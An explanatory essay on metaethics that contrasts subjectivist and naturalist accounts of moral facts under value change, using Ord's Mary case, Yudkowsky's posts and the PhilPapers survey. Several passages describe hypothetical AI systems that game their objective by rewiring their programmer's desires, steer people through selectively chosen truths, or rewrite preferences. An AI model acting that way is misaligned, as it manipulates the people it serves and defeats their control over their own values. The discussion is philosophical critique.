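# Subjectivism and naturalism about moral facts when values can change

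## The question and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what makes the true ones true. Subjectivists and naturalists both think that moral claims such as "cruelty is wrong" can be true or false, and that some are true. They disagree about what makes them true. Subjectivists think it is what someone values, or would value after reflection, while naturalists think it is facts about the world, such as facts about suffering or human flourishing, which hold whatever anyone values. The disagreement is easiest to see when a person's values change, because the two sides may then differ over what she ought to have done before the change, what she ought to do after it, and whether she was right to let it happen.

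### Mary

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied a simple case in 2008, in an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky had rejected Ord's summary of his metaethics, on which "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I had full information. Ord also thought that formula was false, but he wanted to know what Yudkowsky would replace it with, so he described a woman named Mary who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments, if she heard them, would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would lead her to value anything else. Ord granted that nobody is like this.

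Suppose Mary has a free evening each week and can spend it at a concert, which she would enjoy, or helping at a shelter, which would add more pleasure overall but less to her own. She first hears the arguments on Tuesday. What is the right thing for her to do on Monday evening and on Wednesday evening, and what would make either answer true?

One answer looks only to what Mary values at the time. The concert is right on Monday and the shelter on Wednesday, and nothing she heard on Tuesday shows that she chose badly the night before. Another looks to what she would value once she had heard the arguments, and then the shelter is right on both evenings. A naturalist might reach the same verdict by another road. If rightness just is the property of producing the most pleasure overall, the shelter is right on both evenings, and it would still be right if the arguments had left Mary cold. (A naturalist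 with a different theory of which natural fact rightness is could also conclude that the concert was right all along and that the arguments led her astray.)

Yudkowsky replied that the question behind Mary's "should" already includes her responsiveness to the arguments as well as her present selfishness, so its extrapolated form may well be about everyone's pleasure. In *[SEQ RERUN] Morality as Fixed Computation*, a 2012 discussion of the post, one reader supposed that Mary's sensitivity to moral arguments comes from a bug in her brain and that she otherwise fully endorses her selfish desires. It is then much less clear that the arguments bring out what she cares about, since they may only be exploiting the bug. The naturalist's verdict about the shelter still stands, but the naturalist can no longer treat Mary's conversion as much evidence that the verdict is correct.

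### Which comes first, the valuing or the value

Mary's *moral conception* consists of everything she values and her ways of judging and revising those values. A community can have one too. The distinction between the two parts already matters on Monday, when her moral conception includes openness to the arguments but she does not yet value everyone's pleasure.

*Subjectivism* is the view that moral claims can be true and that someone's attitudes, actual or idealised, make them true. Idealised attitudes are those a person would have after some improvement, such as gaining full information or reflecting at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives a similar definition and warns against two confusions. First, a subjectivist need not think that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", which is only one version of the view. Second, subjectivism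 is not the same as relativism, on which moral truth varies from person to person or society to society. A subjectivist could hold that the attitudes of a single ideal observer settle what is right for everybody. The definition leaves open the important question of whose attitudes count.

*Naturalist realism*, or naturalism for short, is the view that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study, and that they hold regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Naturalists need to explain which natural facts these are and how a word like "right" comes to refer to them.

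In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Subjectivists and naturalists disagree over a similar question about people and rightness. Subjectivists hold that a thing is right because people value it, while naturalists hold that people value it, when they judge well, because it is right.

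Sobel (2017), who defends subjectivism in *How to be a Subjectivist*, thinks the view does worst on morality. He starts with matters of taste. If Mary prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and knows what both are like, it is hard to believe that anything other than her liking gives her a reason to choose chocolate. The attitudes he has in mind here are liking and wanting; he finds it far less tempting to say that a thing is valuable because someone *believes* it is. He hopes to extend the account to a person's well-being and her reasons for action. But he accepts that Socrates' question counts against explaining moral requirements by attitudes, since what morality requires of an agent seems not to depend on what the agent cares about.

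One drawback, Sobel points out, is that if all of Mary's reasons come from her own concerns, a moral requirement that does not come from them cannot have authority over her merely by being a moral requirement. Someone who follows him could say that helping at the shelter is morally right on Monday but that Mary has no reason to do it that day. So what is right may differ from what Mary has reason to do, and a subjectivist about reasons need not be a subjectivist about morality. Subjectivism about *moral* claims is the bolder position, and the ice cream example gives it only limited support.

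### Mind-independent facts about minds

In the dispute between subjectivism and naturalism, a fact is *mind-independent* if nobody's attitudes towards the thing judged make it a fact. Such a fact can still depend on minds in other ways. For example, a naturalist may think cruelty is wrong because it causes suffering, which is mental. If that kind of dependence were enough for subjectivism, nearly everyone would be a subjectivist, because whether an action is right or wrong almost always has something to do with intentions, pleasures or pains.

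The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral facts with facts about belief. A man's belief that it is raining is a fact about his mind, but he doesn't have that belief because someone judges that he does. Everyone could be wrong about what he believes, perhaps even the man himself. Similarly, an act may be wrong because of the pain it causes, regardless of whether anyone approves or disapproves of it. On that naturalist account, if everyone came to approve of cruelty, its victims would hurt as much as before and it would be just as wrong.

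Some philosophers prefer to leave mind-independence out of the definition of realism. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord calls someone a moral realist if they hold that moral judgements can be true and often are. Subjectivists are realists by that standard, which the encyclopedia calls minimal realism. The looser definition doesn't change the substance of the dispute, but it makes counts of realists harder to interpret.

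In a broad sense of "naturalism", subjectivism can count as naturalist. Attitudes are natural facts, which psychologists study with ordinary methods, so a person who thinks that attitudes make acts right has so far brought in nothing from outside the natural world. Some philosophers have defended subjectivism on those grounds. It conflicts with the narrower thesis that moral facts are both natural and independent of what anyone thinks of them. Sobel separates subjectivism from naturalism altogether. One can hold that Mary's liking for chocolate gives her a reason to eat it, and also that being a reason for something is not a natural relation. He suspects that philosophers have overrated naturalism as an argument for subjectivism, since several rival views can also claim to fit a natural world.

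### The neighbouring views, and who holds them

The usual classification includes four other positions. Non-naturalists agree with naturalists that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, but deny that they are natural facts. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state truths but systematically fail, roughly as atheists think about religious claims. Expressivists think that a person who calls stealing wrong is primarily voicing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing anything. A. J. Ayer's early version compared "stealing money is wrong" to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever results from a suitable procedure of reasoning, or follows from the standpoint of a creature that already values things. Like subjectivists, many constructivists take attitudes to be more basic than moral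 truths. Kantian constructivists tend to add that every agent who reasons properly would reach the same moral conclusions.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, 1,024 respondents could endorse one or more of five views.

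| View | Accept or lean towards | Endorsed this view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Other | 17.9% | |

Naturalist realism comes out ahead, though well short of a majority. Subjectivism was not on the list, so we can't tell how many respondents hold it. Some subjectivists presumably chose constructivism and some "other", and one with Sayre-McCord's usage in mind could consistently have answered "moral realism" to the simpler question. Outside ethics, respondents divided almost evenly. On aesthetic value, 44% chose objective and 41% subjective, and on the meaning of life, 33% chose subjective and 32% objective. That fits Sobel's thought that attitudes make a more tempting foundation elsewhere than in morality. These answers are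 evidence about what philosophers find tempting, and philosophers could be wrong.

### How values change

A *value change* is a change in what someone values for its own sake. Many changes of mind are not value changes. Sobel gives the example of a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol and tonic because he thinks it is gin and tonic. If he learns the truth, he stops wanting it, but he still wants a pleasant drink. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a harder case. People who study ascetic philosophies seem to train themselves to want what is easy to get, and the reader suggested that nobody would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that such people change their means but not their ultimate ends, then admitted that this would be very hard to test. That seems right, because an ascetic who at first values simplicity as a route to contentment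 may well come to value it for its own sake, and may be unable to say when the change happened.

Real value changes have different causes, and Mary could arrive at her new values by any of them.

- **Fact.** She had assumed that other people feel things only faintly, and she learns that they do not.
- **Argument.** Someone asks her why pleasure should matter only when it is hers, and she finds that she has no answer.
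- **Experience.** She spends a winter nursing a sick neighbour and comes to care how he feels.
- **Brute cause.** Someone slips a drug into her tea.

Values can change in any direction. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a pill that makes him want to kill people. He concludes that killing them would still not be right, and that although he might do it, something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

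Knowing which of the four causes changed someone's values is a clue to whether the change is an improvement, but it does not settle the matter. Yudkowsky at first approved of changes that come from learning a new fact and disapproved of changes that come from a drug, and he said that these were themselves moral judgements. A reader replied that Yudkowsky would surely distrust an artificial intelligence that tried to persuade him by telling him only new facts. Yudkowsky conceded that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and would not trust others to tell him the truth. A persuader who chooses which true things Mary hears, and in which order, may steer her about as effectively as a drug could. Experience is also hard to classify, since a winter of nursing teaches Mary what illness is like and also leaves her attached to one particular neighbour.

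### What "stable" means

A moral view can be stable under value change in one respect and unstable in another, so it helps to put four separate questions to each view:

1. Does a change of attitude alone change what is right?
2. Can a person's present values be mistaken, even fundamentally?
3. Do people before and after the change mean the same thing by "right"?
4. Does it follow from the view which changes a person should accept?

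The word "alone" in the list matters because a change in attitude can also change an act's effects. If Mary comes to love opera, giving her an opera ticket becomes a kinder act, and any naturalist who counts pleasure as morally relevant will agree, because the ticket now brings her more pleasure. The test is whether an act could go from wrong to right merely because someone's attitude to it changed, while its effects on everybody stayed the same.

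Yudkowsky gives an example of what can go wrong if changing what people want can change what is good. A machine built to "do what I want" scores outcomes by how strongly its programmer desires a thing and how much of that thing exists. Twenty units of something he weakly desires score 20, and thirty units of something he strongly desires score 60. If what he currently wants is scarce and iron atoms are plentiful, the machine scores best by altering him until he craves iron and then producing a great deal of it. Yudkowsky argues that people do not judge a future good simply because the brains in it want something and that thing exists. A determined subjectivist could reject this appeal to intuition, but the intuition is strong and widely shared.

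Everyone agrees that a person can make shallow mistakes, by having her facts wrong or reasoning badly about means. The dispute is over whether her values can be mistaken. Mary on Monday might count as mistaken because there are arguments that would change her mind. *The Meaning of Right* allows for this kind of mistake, since Yudkowsky regards his present values as an approximation to those he would have after hearing all the arguments, so far as there is a coherent answer to what those would be. But suppose another woman, Ruth, is selfish like Mary, and no argument, fact or experience that she would count as an improvement could ever change her mind. If Ruth is mistaken, she is making a *fundamental moral error*, and something outside her own moral conception has to make it an error. A naturalist can say what that might be, and so can a subjectivist who judges Ruth by other people's attitudes,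 but a subjectivist who judges her by her own attitudes, however idealised, cannot.

Ord asked whether a person whose preferences change late in life means something different by "should" before and after the change, or was incorrect at one of those times. If the meaning shifts, Mary's Monday claim that she should go to the concert and her Wednesday claim that she should have gone to the shelter do not contradict each other, and her sense of having been wrong is an illusion. The same problem arises between two people at a single time. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky quotes a critic's case in which Bob condemns abortion and Sally disagrees with him. The critic argues that if Bob's claim is only about what Bob's morality prohibits, there may be nothing for Sally to dispute. Yudkowsky answers that there is, because Bob has no direct and infallible access to what his own morality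 implies. This explains how Bob could be wrong, but it does not show that he and Sally are arguing about the same thing unless their moralities fundamentally agree, which Yudkowsky thinks likely for most human beings and some of his readers doubted. Rigid designation, a philosophical device that makes a word refer to the same thing in every situation under discussion, would not solve this problem if Bob's word referred to one thing and Sally's to another.

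That leaves the practical question of which changes to accept, and a view may answer the other three questions well but offer little help with this one. A naturalist can tell Mary to accept whatever brings her values closer to the moral facts, but on Monday she doesn't know whether the arguments will do that. Judging a change by how far it would take her from her present values is no better. Tom McCabe, another of Yudkowsky's readers, imagined an outside power reprogramming everyone to enjoy murder, and asked whether an AI that serves human values should then restore the old preferences or act on the new ones. When someone replied that he would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously, McCabe asked him whether, if he had been born in 1800 and brought forward to the present, he would have refused on the same grounds to listen to the modern case against slavery.

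In Ord's more abstract version, a person's values change twice. The person approves of the second set of values while holding the first, and of the third while holding the second, but would not have approved of the third while holding the first. The question is whether two good changes have added up to a bad one. Yudkowsky replied that this is what progress looks like, since the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. He may be right about the Greeks, but a slow corruption in which each step looks fine to the person taking it would produce the same pattern of approvals.

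## Present values as the standard

The simplest form of subjectivism takes people's attitudes as they are, without any improvement, and lets those attitudes settle what is right. Its faults are easy to find, and the better versions of subjectivism are largely attempts to repair them. For an individual, *simple subjectivism* gives these truth conditions:

> When a speaker says "X is right", the statement is true if and only if the speaker approves of X at that time.

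The version for communities replaces the speaker with the group:

> "X is right", said by a member of a community at a time, is true if and only if most members of that community approve of X at that time.

Under simple subjectivism, whether a moral remark is true depends on the speaker's attitudes when she makes it. Suppose Mary went to the concert on Monday, heard the arguments on Tuesday, and on Wednesday wishes she had gone to the shelter. If she now says "Monday's concert was right", her remark is false, because she now disapproves of having gone. On a different theory, the remark's truth would depend on the attitudes of the person acting, at the time she acts. Mary's remark would then be true, because she approved of going at the time. But a bystander would also have to admit that a torturer who approves of torture is acting rightly. Under simple subjectivism, a bystander who disapproves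 of the torture says something true when he says "that is wrong".

### Error and reform

According to simple subjectivism, Mary speaks truly on Monday when she says that the concert is right, and again on Wednesday when she says that the shelter was right all along. The two remarks conflict no more than "I'm hungry" before lunch and "I'm not hungry" after it. She was mistaken on Monday only if she misread her own attitudes or got some ordinary fact wrong.

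It follows that no change of values can correct an error. Whatever Mary comes to approve of, her new judgements will be true by her new attitudes, even if she has gone from generosity to selfishness or her values were changed by something in her tea. She can always disapprove of her earlier self, but her earlier judgements were also true by the attitudes she held then.

A community's present values are a worse standard than an individual's. Suppose that 900 of a town's 1,000 people approve of keeping slaves, and a woman there says that slavery is wrong. By the community version, her statement is false, and her opponents could refute it with a show of hands. If she persuades enough neighbours that more than 500 people oppose slavery, her statement becomes true, though nothing about the slaves' lives has changed. Her arguments are also irrelevant to whether she is right, because the pain of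 a whipping is no evidence about how many people approve of whipping. At best, they create the majority that will make her right. On the individual version, "slavery is wrong" is true whenever she says it, but "slavery is right" is just as true when the slaveholder says it.

Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, imagines a man, Freddy, who takes this view of his own moral words. Freddy uses the word "blad" to express disapproval, and thinks he applies it correctly whenever he applies it. If he says that kicking dogs is blad and someone asks why, he can answer that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it, but neither answer gives anyone else a reason to agree. His attitudes may also be fickle, in which case nobody can predict from today's remarks what he will disapprove of tomorrow. Sinclair concludes that "blad" cannot serve the purpose of a moral word, which is to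 help people coordinate what they do and feel. Freddy could mention the dog's pain, but on his own account the pain only explains why he disapproves and doesn't make his use of the word correct.

People accept this sort of relativity in some areas. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers two people who disagree about whether Turner or Pollock is the better painter. If argument runs out, we may conclude that each was speaking relative to his own sensibility and that they never really disagreed. Smith argues that we resist the same conclusion about justice and go on thinking that at least one party to a moral dispute is mistaken. A subjectivist who said we ought to stop resisting it would be proposing a change in what people mean by moral words, when he had set out to describe what they mean.

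### The machine that serves desires

Simple subjectivism has a further consequence for anyone who can influence attitudes. A man who cheats on his taxes and disapproves of cheating can bring his conduct and attitudes into line either by no longer cheating or by no longer disapproving of it. Either way he ends up doing what he approves of, and if he changes his attitude, "cheating is right" is then true when he says it.

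Yudkowsky's machine, built to "do what I want", follows the second course. The scores he gave it in 2008 fit a rule that multiplies the amount of the desired thing by the strength of the desire, counting a weak desire as one and a strong desire as two.

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly desires X | +20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | +60 |

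The programmer starts in the top row, where the best available score is 20. The machine does better by first moving him to the bottom row. His objections don't enter the calculation, because he has stopped objecting by the time the 30 units exist.

Yudkowsky considers several patches and thinks they all fail. A designer could cap the score so that strong desires count for no more than weak ones, but the machine would still score higher by making the programmer want something it is certain to be able to supply. (If X is available only half the time and Y always is, the machine does better when he wants Y.) A designer could forbid the machine to change him at all, but then it couldn't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. Or the designer could ban a list of methods, but a clever enough machine would score higher by finding a method that wasn't on the list.

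Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had missed an easier patch. One suggested that the machine should hold the desire constant and let the score vary only with what exists. Another proposed defining human values by what happened before anyone switched the machine on, so that nothing it did to people afterwards could raise the score. In the table, this confines the machine to the top row. It makes 20 units of X, and Y adds nothing to its score, however the programmer has changed.

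The patch removes the incentive to tamper, but it also holds the programmer to what he wanted on the first day, including anything he would later have learned to regret.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky thinks moral philosophy has a fault matching the one in the machine, and he explains it with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first is designed to compute 2 + 3, while the second is designed to compute what it will itself display.

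Simple subjectivism treats people like a calculator that only reports what it will display. If a bent wire makes this calculator display 6, then 6 is the correct answer, whereas an ordinary calculator that displayed 6 for 2 + 3 would be wrong. No fault in its wiring could make the self-reporting calculator wrong, so its answers are useless as arithmetic. Similarly, if simple subjectivism is true, someone wondering whether to keep a promise is wondering what they will approve of, and any answer is correct as soon as they give it. But people deciding whether to keep a promise usually think about the friend who is relying on them, not about what they will approve of.

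Yudkowsky then supposes that the first calculator cannot inspect its own circuits, so it does not know what question it is asking, and that it wants to build a cleverer machine to help. The helper should find the question in the calculator's circuits and answer it. It must not be given a point whenever the calculator asks a question and the matching answer appears, because it could then score by rewiring the calculator to ask something easy.

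A mind can contain a question without being what makes an answer correct, and Yudkowsky thinks human minds contain moral questions in this way. On his account, "I should do X" means that X answers a very long question about whether people are safe, how everyone can have more fun, how they can have more control over their lives, and many other things. The question is written in the speaker's brain, but it isn't about what the speaker wants. If this is right, the way to avoid the faults of simple subjectivism is to use present attitudes to identify a standard and then keep that standard fixed when attitudes change.

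### Tying the word to actual approval

We can do this with rigid designation. Abraham Lincoln won the American presidential election of 1860. When we describe a history in which Stephen Douglas won instead, "the winner of 1860" refers to Douglas, but "Lincoln" still refers to Lincoln. The name, unlike the description, is a rigid designator because it refers to the same person in both histories.

In simple subjectivism, "right" refers to whatever people approve of in the situation being described, just as "the winner of the 1860 election" refers to whoever won in that situation. In *rigidified subjectivism*, "right" refers to what we actually approve of, such as sparing people pain and keeping our commitments to them, even when we describe situations in which people approve of something else. It works like the name "Lincoln", which refers to the same man even when we describe a situation in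 which he lost the election.

*The Meaning of Right* puts much the same idea in terms of functions. One could treat "sexy" as a function with two inputs, an admirer and the person admired, so that the output varies with the admirer. Or one could fix a particular admirer's taste in advance, which leaves only the person admired as input. Yudkowsky takes "right" to have one input, so the standard for what is right doesn't vary with the attitudes of whoever is in the situation.

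His murder pill example shows the difference best. In it, everyone in some possible world has swallowed a pill that makes them approve of murder. People in either our world or theirs can say "murder is wrong" about murders in their own world or in the other.

| | Judging murders in the world without the pill | Judging murders in the pill world |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoken in the world without the pill** | Unrepaired: true. Repaired: true. | Unrepaired: false. Repaired: true. |
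| **Spoken in the pill world** | Unrepaired: true. Repaired: false. | Unrepaired: false. Repaired: false. |

Without the repair, whether murder is wrong in a world depends on the attitudes of the people in that world. We would have to say that murders in the pill world are not wrong, because people there do not disapprove of them. With the repair, "wrong" as we use it is tied to the attitudes we actually have, so we can say that murder would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

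Using present values as the standard has a real advantage, because it fits a conviction that *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* describes. People insist that a change in our moral feelings would not change what is right or wrong. They are less insistent about food. If everyone had found liquorice revolting, many of us would be content to say that it would have been revolting.

The word "actually" does not fully handle values that change over time. If everyone really takes the pill next Tuesday, the days before and after are both part of the actual world, so "what we actually approve of" could mean what we approve of before taking it or after. The repaired view must therefore also specify a time, and the natural choice is the moment of speaking.

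If "right" and "wrong" are tied to the speaker's present values, most people today can truly say that slavery was wrong in 1800 in the towns that approved of it, and that it would still be wrong if approval returned. But if a slaveholder in 1800 tied "right" to what his town then approved of, he also spoke truly when he said that slavery was right, and his verdict covered our century as well as his. What the woman who went from door to door said was still false until she had her majority. Fixing the standard to the present lets people judge other times, but it doesn't change any generation's verdict on itself.

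David Lewis gave the general form of such theories in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009), a symposium paper first published in 1989. He holds that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. This makes him an idealising subjectivist, but his definition raises the same problem about other possible worlds as the simpler view. He asks who "we" are and what modal status the definition has, which bears on whether values would have been different if we had been. Lewis considered rigidifying, but he thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it.

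### Blackburn's reply for expressivists

Expressivism seems to face a similar problem. If calling murder wrong expresses an attitude, one might expect murder to stop being wrong when the attitude disappears. Blackburn reports a critic's example of a man who has no sympathy for some minority in his society. The critic claims that, on Blackburn's account, this man has no obligation to refrain from abusing them.

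Simon Blackburn's *quasi-realism* is the project of showing that expressivists are entitled to talk much as realists do. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, identifies four steps in Blackburn's response to the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it. First, Blackburn takes the claim to be equivalent to the conditional "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". Second, he explains what attitudes a person would express by asserting or denying that conditional. Third, he points out that on this understanding the conditional is itself a moral claim, so an expressivist may reject it on moral grounds. Fourth, he rejects it because he finds it repugnant.

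Sinclair's version makes it clearer what is repugnant about it. A person who accepts the conditional endorses forming moral attitudes based on what one already approves of, while ignoring what happens to the dog. We can disapprove of people who form their attitudes like that, just as we disapprove of people who form them out of prejudice or fear. If Sinclair suddenly became enthusiastic about torture, he would start calling it right, but his judgement would be misguided because torture would still cause the same pain.

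Nick Zangwill objected that this makes mind-independence look like one moral opinion among others, when someone who thinks approval makes things right seems not to understand what moral words are for. Sinclair agrees that such a person doesn't understand this, but thinks an expressivist can explain why, since Freddy's "blad" fails to do what people have moral words for.

Blackburn's reply resembles rigidification in that both judge the pill world by our present attitudes. But expressivism accounts better for disagreement between the two worlds. On the rigidified view, "murder is right" said in the pill world and "murder is wrong" said in ours are both true and don't conflict. For an expressivist, the two speakers express opposed attitudes to the same acts, so they disagree.

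Berker's own objection is to Blackburn's first step, and it is damaging. Two things can vary together without the first depending on the second. Suppose that acts are morally required when and because they maximise happiness, and that a certain act does so. Then if the act weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. But nobody would say that it maximises happiness *because* it is required. So "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong" doesn't mean the same as "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it", and denying the first claim doesn't amount to denying the second. Berker thinks expressivists could give a better account of "because" by starting from the reasons on which people base their attitudes, though he sees a problem with that account too.

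The point is a bigger problem for rigidified subjectivism, on which wrongness does depend on our attitudes. A rigidified subjectivist can say that murder would have been wrong whatever people felt about it, but she must still explain its wrongness by our actual disapproval. She therefore gives the same answer as an ordinary subjectivist to this version of Socrates' question to Euthyphro, that murder is wrong because we disapprove of it.

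### After the pill

The repair works as well for the people who took the pill, shown in the bottom row of the table, as it does for us. When they call murder right, they speak truly because they tie the word to what they approve of. They can also say that murder would still have been right if, as in our world, they had never taken the pill and had gone on hating murder.

On one reading of Yudkowsky, this isn't a problem, because what "right" means is distinct from what gives it that meaning. "Right" means something like "protects life, makes people happy, treats them fairly", and the speaker's desires explain only why she uses the word for those things. Similarly, facts about English speakers explain why "seven" names the number seven, but they don't make seven prime. So a person who says that murder is wrong is talking about victims, not her own desires. The people in the pill world use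 the word "right" for a different subject, so they aren't disagreeing with us.

Critics of this version of the position reply that it only moves the subjectivity from what moral words mean to why they mean it. A speaker could know without any inquiry that her deepest values are the right ones, since "right" would have meant those values whatever they were. Defenders answer, correctly, that people are often wrong about their deepest values, but this doesn't help with Ruth, the selfish woman who would stay selfish through any change she counts as an improvement. She may know her own values perfectly well, and then "I should look after myself" is true when she says it, for the same reason that our opposite claim is true when we say it.

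Yudkowsky has resisted the comparison with rigid designation because the word is not what he cares about. In *The Meaning of Right*, three people find a pie, and one of them insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky argues that fairness is still a third each, because fairness isn't whatever everyone present thinks is fair. If the greedy man uses the sound "fair" to mean getting the whole pie, fairness itself doesn't change. This seems right as a point about words, but someone troubled by the pill world may not care about words either. She may want to know whether anything supports our standard over the one held in that world, apart from its being ours.

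Smith explains why people find this disturbing by comparing two kinds of devotion. The citizens of Leningrad fought for their city during the siege, and could presumably have listed what they loved about it. If someone had asked why they loved those things and not things in Berlin, they would have said that they grew up in Leningrad, and the answer would not have bothered them. They also would not have disapproved of Berliners for loving Berlin.

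Suppose I care about justice and you care only about yourself, neither of us can persuade the other, and the difference is due to upbringing. Smith thinks I can then no longer disapprove of you, only dislike the way you are, because disapproval implies that you are making some kind of mistake. A dislike is something a person might give up. For example, Smith finds it annoying when people grin constantly, but he would gladly stop minding if someone gave him a way to do it and a reason to.

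A defender of rigidification may answer that the dislike of injustice is special. I dislike you for not caring about justice, and I also dislike the person I would be if I stopped caring, so I can't calmly consider giving the attitude up. Smith once suggested something similar, but he now replies that if I cared only for myself, I would likewise dislike the person I am now for wasting his time on justice. Because the dislike is mutual, the arbitrariness that caused the alarm remains.

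This seems to me the most serious difficulty for any view that uses only present values as the standard, but Smith's solution has its own difficulty. He thinks we conceive of morality as something that reason requires, so that a person who doesn't care about justice is failing to respond to reasons that hold for everyone. This describes what people hope for from morality, but it doesn't settle whether they can have it. Blackburn calls the knock-down argument that bad people are unreasonable the "holy grail" of moral philosophy, and he thinks nobody will find it. Lewis also thought that calling the requirement rational would be a verbal trick. Smith accepts that if there are no such requirements of reason, then claims of the form "X is right" are, strictly speaking, all false.

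Yudkowsky would advise them to stop hoping for it. He argues that even if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, it would still be up to each person whether to follow it. He seems right that such an announcement wouldn't move a decent person. But that doesn't mean the people in the pill world are mistaken to ignore our values.

### The date of the standard

Fixing the standard at the moment of speaking creates a different problem for Mary. If "right" on Monday is tied to what she ultimately values on Monday, then arguments that change those values on Tuesday can only lead her to do the wrong thing on Wednesday, and she would do well not to listen. The repaired view makes every change in her ultimate values look like a loss beforehand, whereas simple subjectivism made all changes equally good. Neither view allows that she might learn something from such a change.

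Toby Ord pressed Yudkowsky on this point in their 2008 exchange. He proposed that for each person P there is a question, Q_P, such that "I should do X" means that X answers Q_P. He understood that Yudkowsky wanted a fixed question to rule out deliberate tampering with preferences, but he asked where the question comes from. He also asked whether the judgement needs a date if the question comes from what P would want after hearing the best arguments, and whether it matters if a preference changes only because P has acquired better information.

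Yudkowsky answered that "where does it come from" combines several questions. Evolution and culture caused Mary to have the question she has. An outsider could find out what it is by examining her brain. Mary can *justify* an answer to it only by appealing to the question itself. He then described Q_P as a starting state that includes the rules for its own revision. He called the result of applying those rules EV_Q_P, for "extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what the person would want after the revisions.

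The rules for extrapolating values have to be set before the extrapolation. Yudkowsky insists that one cannot define the extrapolated standard as whatever it recommends, because such a definition, like the second calculator, would either never finish or permit anything at all.

On Yudkowsky's view, if a person's preferences change in accordance with something in her present standard or its extrapolation, she has made moral progress and remains within the same "frame of moral reference". He thinks that we share such a frame with the ancient Greeks, but not with a machine interested only in making paperclips. If something she would not have wanted, such as a hostile AI, rewrites her preferences, it harms her and changes her frame of reference. So if the arguments moved Mary by rules she already accepted, she meant the same thing by "right" on Monday and Wednesday, and she was wrong on Monday.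 If she had swallowed the pill on Tuesday instead, what she meant by "right" would have changed.

Ord also asked whether it matters if Mary strongly opposes changing, and it seems to. Yudkowsky brought up religious fundamentalists who may insist that one of their values is never to change. His own approval of changes that come from learning facts was, as he admitted, a moral judgement, and a fundamentalist might not share it. The standard for such a person either includes his refusal to listen, so that learning something could take him outside his own morality, or includes a rule that Yudkowsky supplied and the fundamentalist rejects.

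A second difficulty is that the rules can change too, since Yudkowsky allows for arguments that alter what a person counts as a moral argument. If Mary's rules on Monday and her rules on Wednesday would eventually lead her to the same conclusions, it doesn't matter which day's rules are the standard. But they might lead her to different ones, either because the order in which she hears things affects her conclusions or because a series of changes, each of which she approved at the time, leads her to conclusions she would once have rejected. Then the choice of day matters again, and on each day Mary would favour the rules she has then.

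Tom McCabe imagined an outside power making everyone enjoy murder, a case that resembles the pill. He also asked whether an AI that serves human values should work out what they are once, when its builders switch it on, or keep recalculating as people change. Another reader replied that the AI would act on the earlier morality, which might or might not require undoing the reprogramming. McCabe asked whether the reader meant that the AI would do this or that it should.

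If the AI keeps recalculating people's values, it will help them murder one another once they have come to enjoy it. If it calculates only once, and its builders live in 1800, it may serve slaveholders' values forever. To avoid both outcomes, the standard must treat the campaign against slavery as a proper revision of values and reprogramming people to enjoy murder as interference. Yudkowsky's rules of revision are meant to draw this distinction, but whether they do depends on what people in 1800 already accepted as a good argument, which is partly a historical question.

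### Whether this is relativism

Several readers called Yudkowsky a relativist, which he denied. One of them cited the usual definition, that a relativist believes there is no universal standard for assessing whether an ethical claim is true. This reader granted that whether an act satisfies somebody's set of concerns is a matter of fact. But he found no way in Yudkowsky's position to show that one set of concerns was more correct than another, except by the standards of those sets themselves.

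Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he was willing to call the paperclip machine an abomination, whereas a relativist would have to say that it makes no sense to judge anything so alien. But a person whose moral words express her own standard can apply it to anything, just as the bystander could condemn the torturer.

Yudkowsky and his critics were each right about part of the murder pill table. He denies that truth depends on the column. He thinks murder would be wrong even in a world that approved of it, so he is not a relativist if "relativism" means that approval makes things right wherever it occurs. His critics were pointing to the rows, where the standard that "right" expresses depends on who is speaking, which is also a kind of relativity.

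A similar argument concerns the word "realist". Lewis counted himself a realist because values as he conceived of them do exist. *The Case against Evaluative Realism* replies that this is realism only in a "cheap" sense. Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky is a realist in the stricter sense of naturalist realism, because both hold that someone's attitudes help determine which things count as valuable or right.

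The rows matter because anyone can use them. One critic wrote a speech in which a slaveholder, arguing in Yudkowsky's style, says that he and the abolitionists have no real disagreement. He says everybody knows that "morality" is about the proper relation between the races, while the abolitionists are interested in something else, which an accurate dictionary would call "abolitionism". Once someone corrects the translation, he says, the two sides will agree about both what is moral and what is abolitionist. The speech is absurd because slaveholders and abolitionists plainly disagreed about the same thing.

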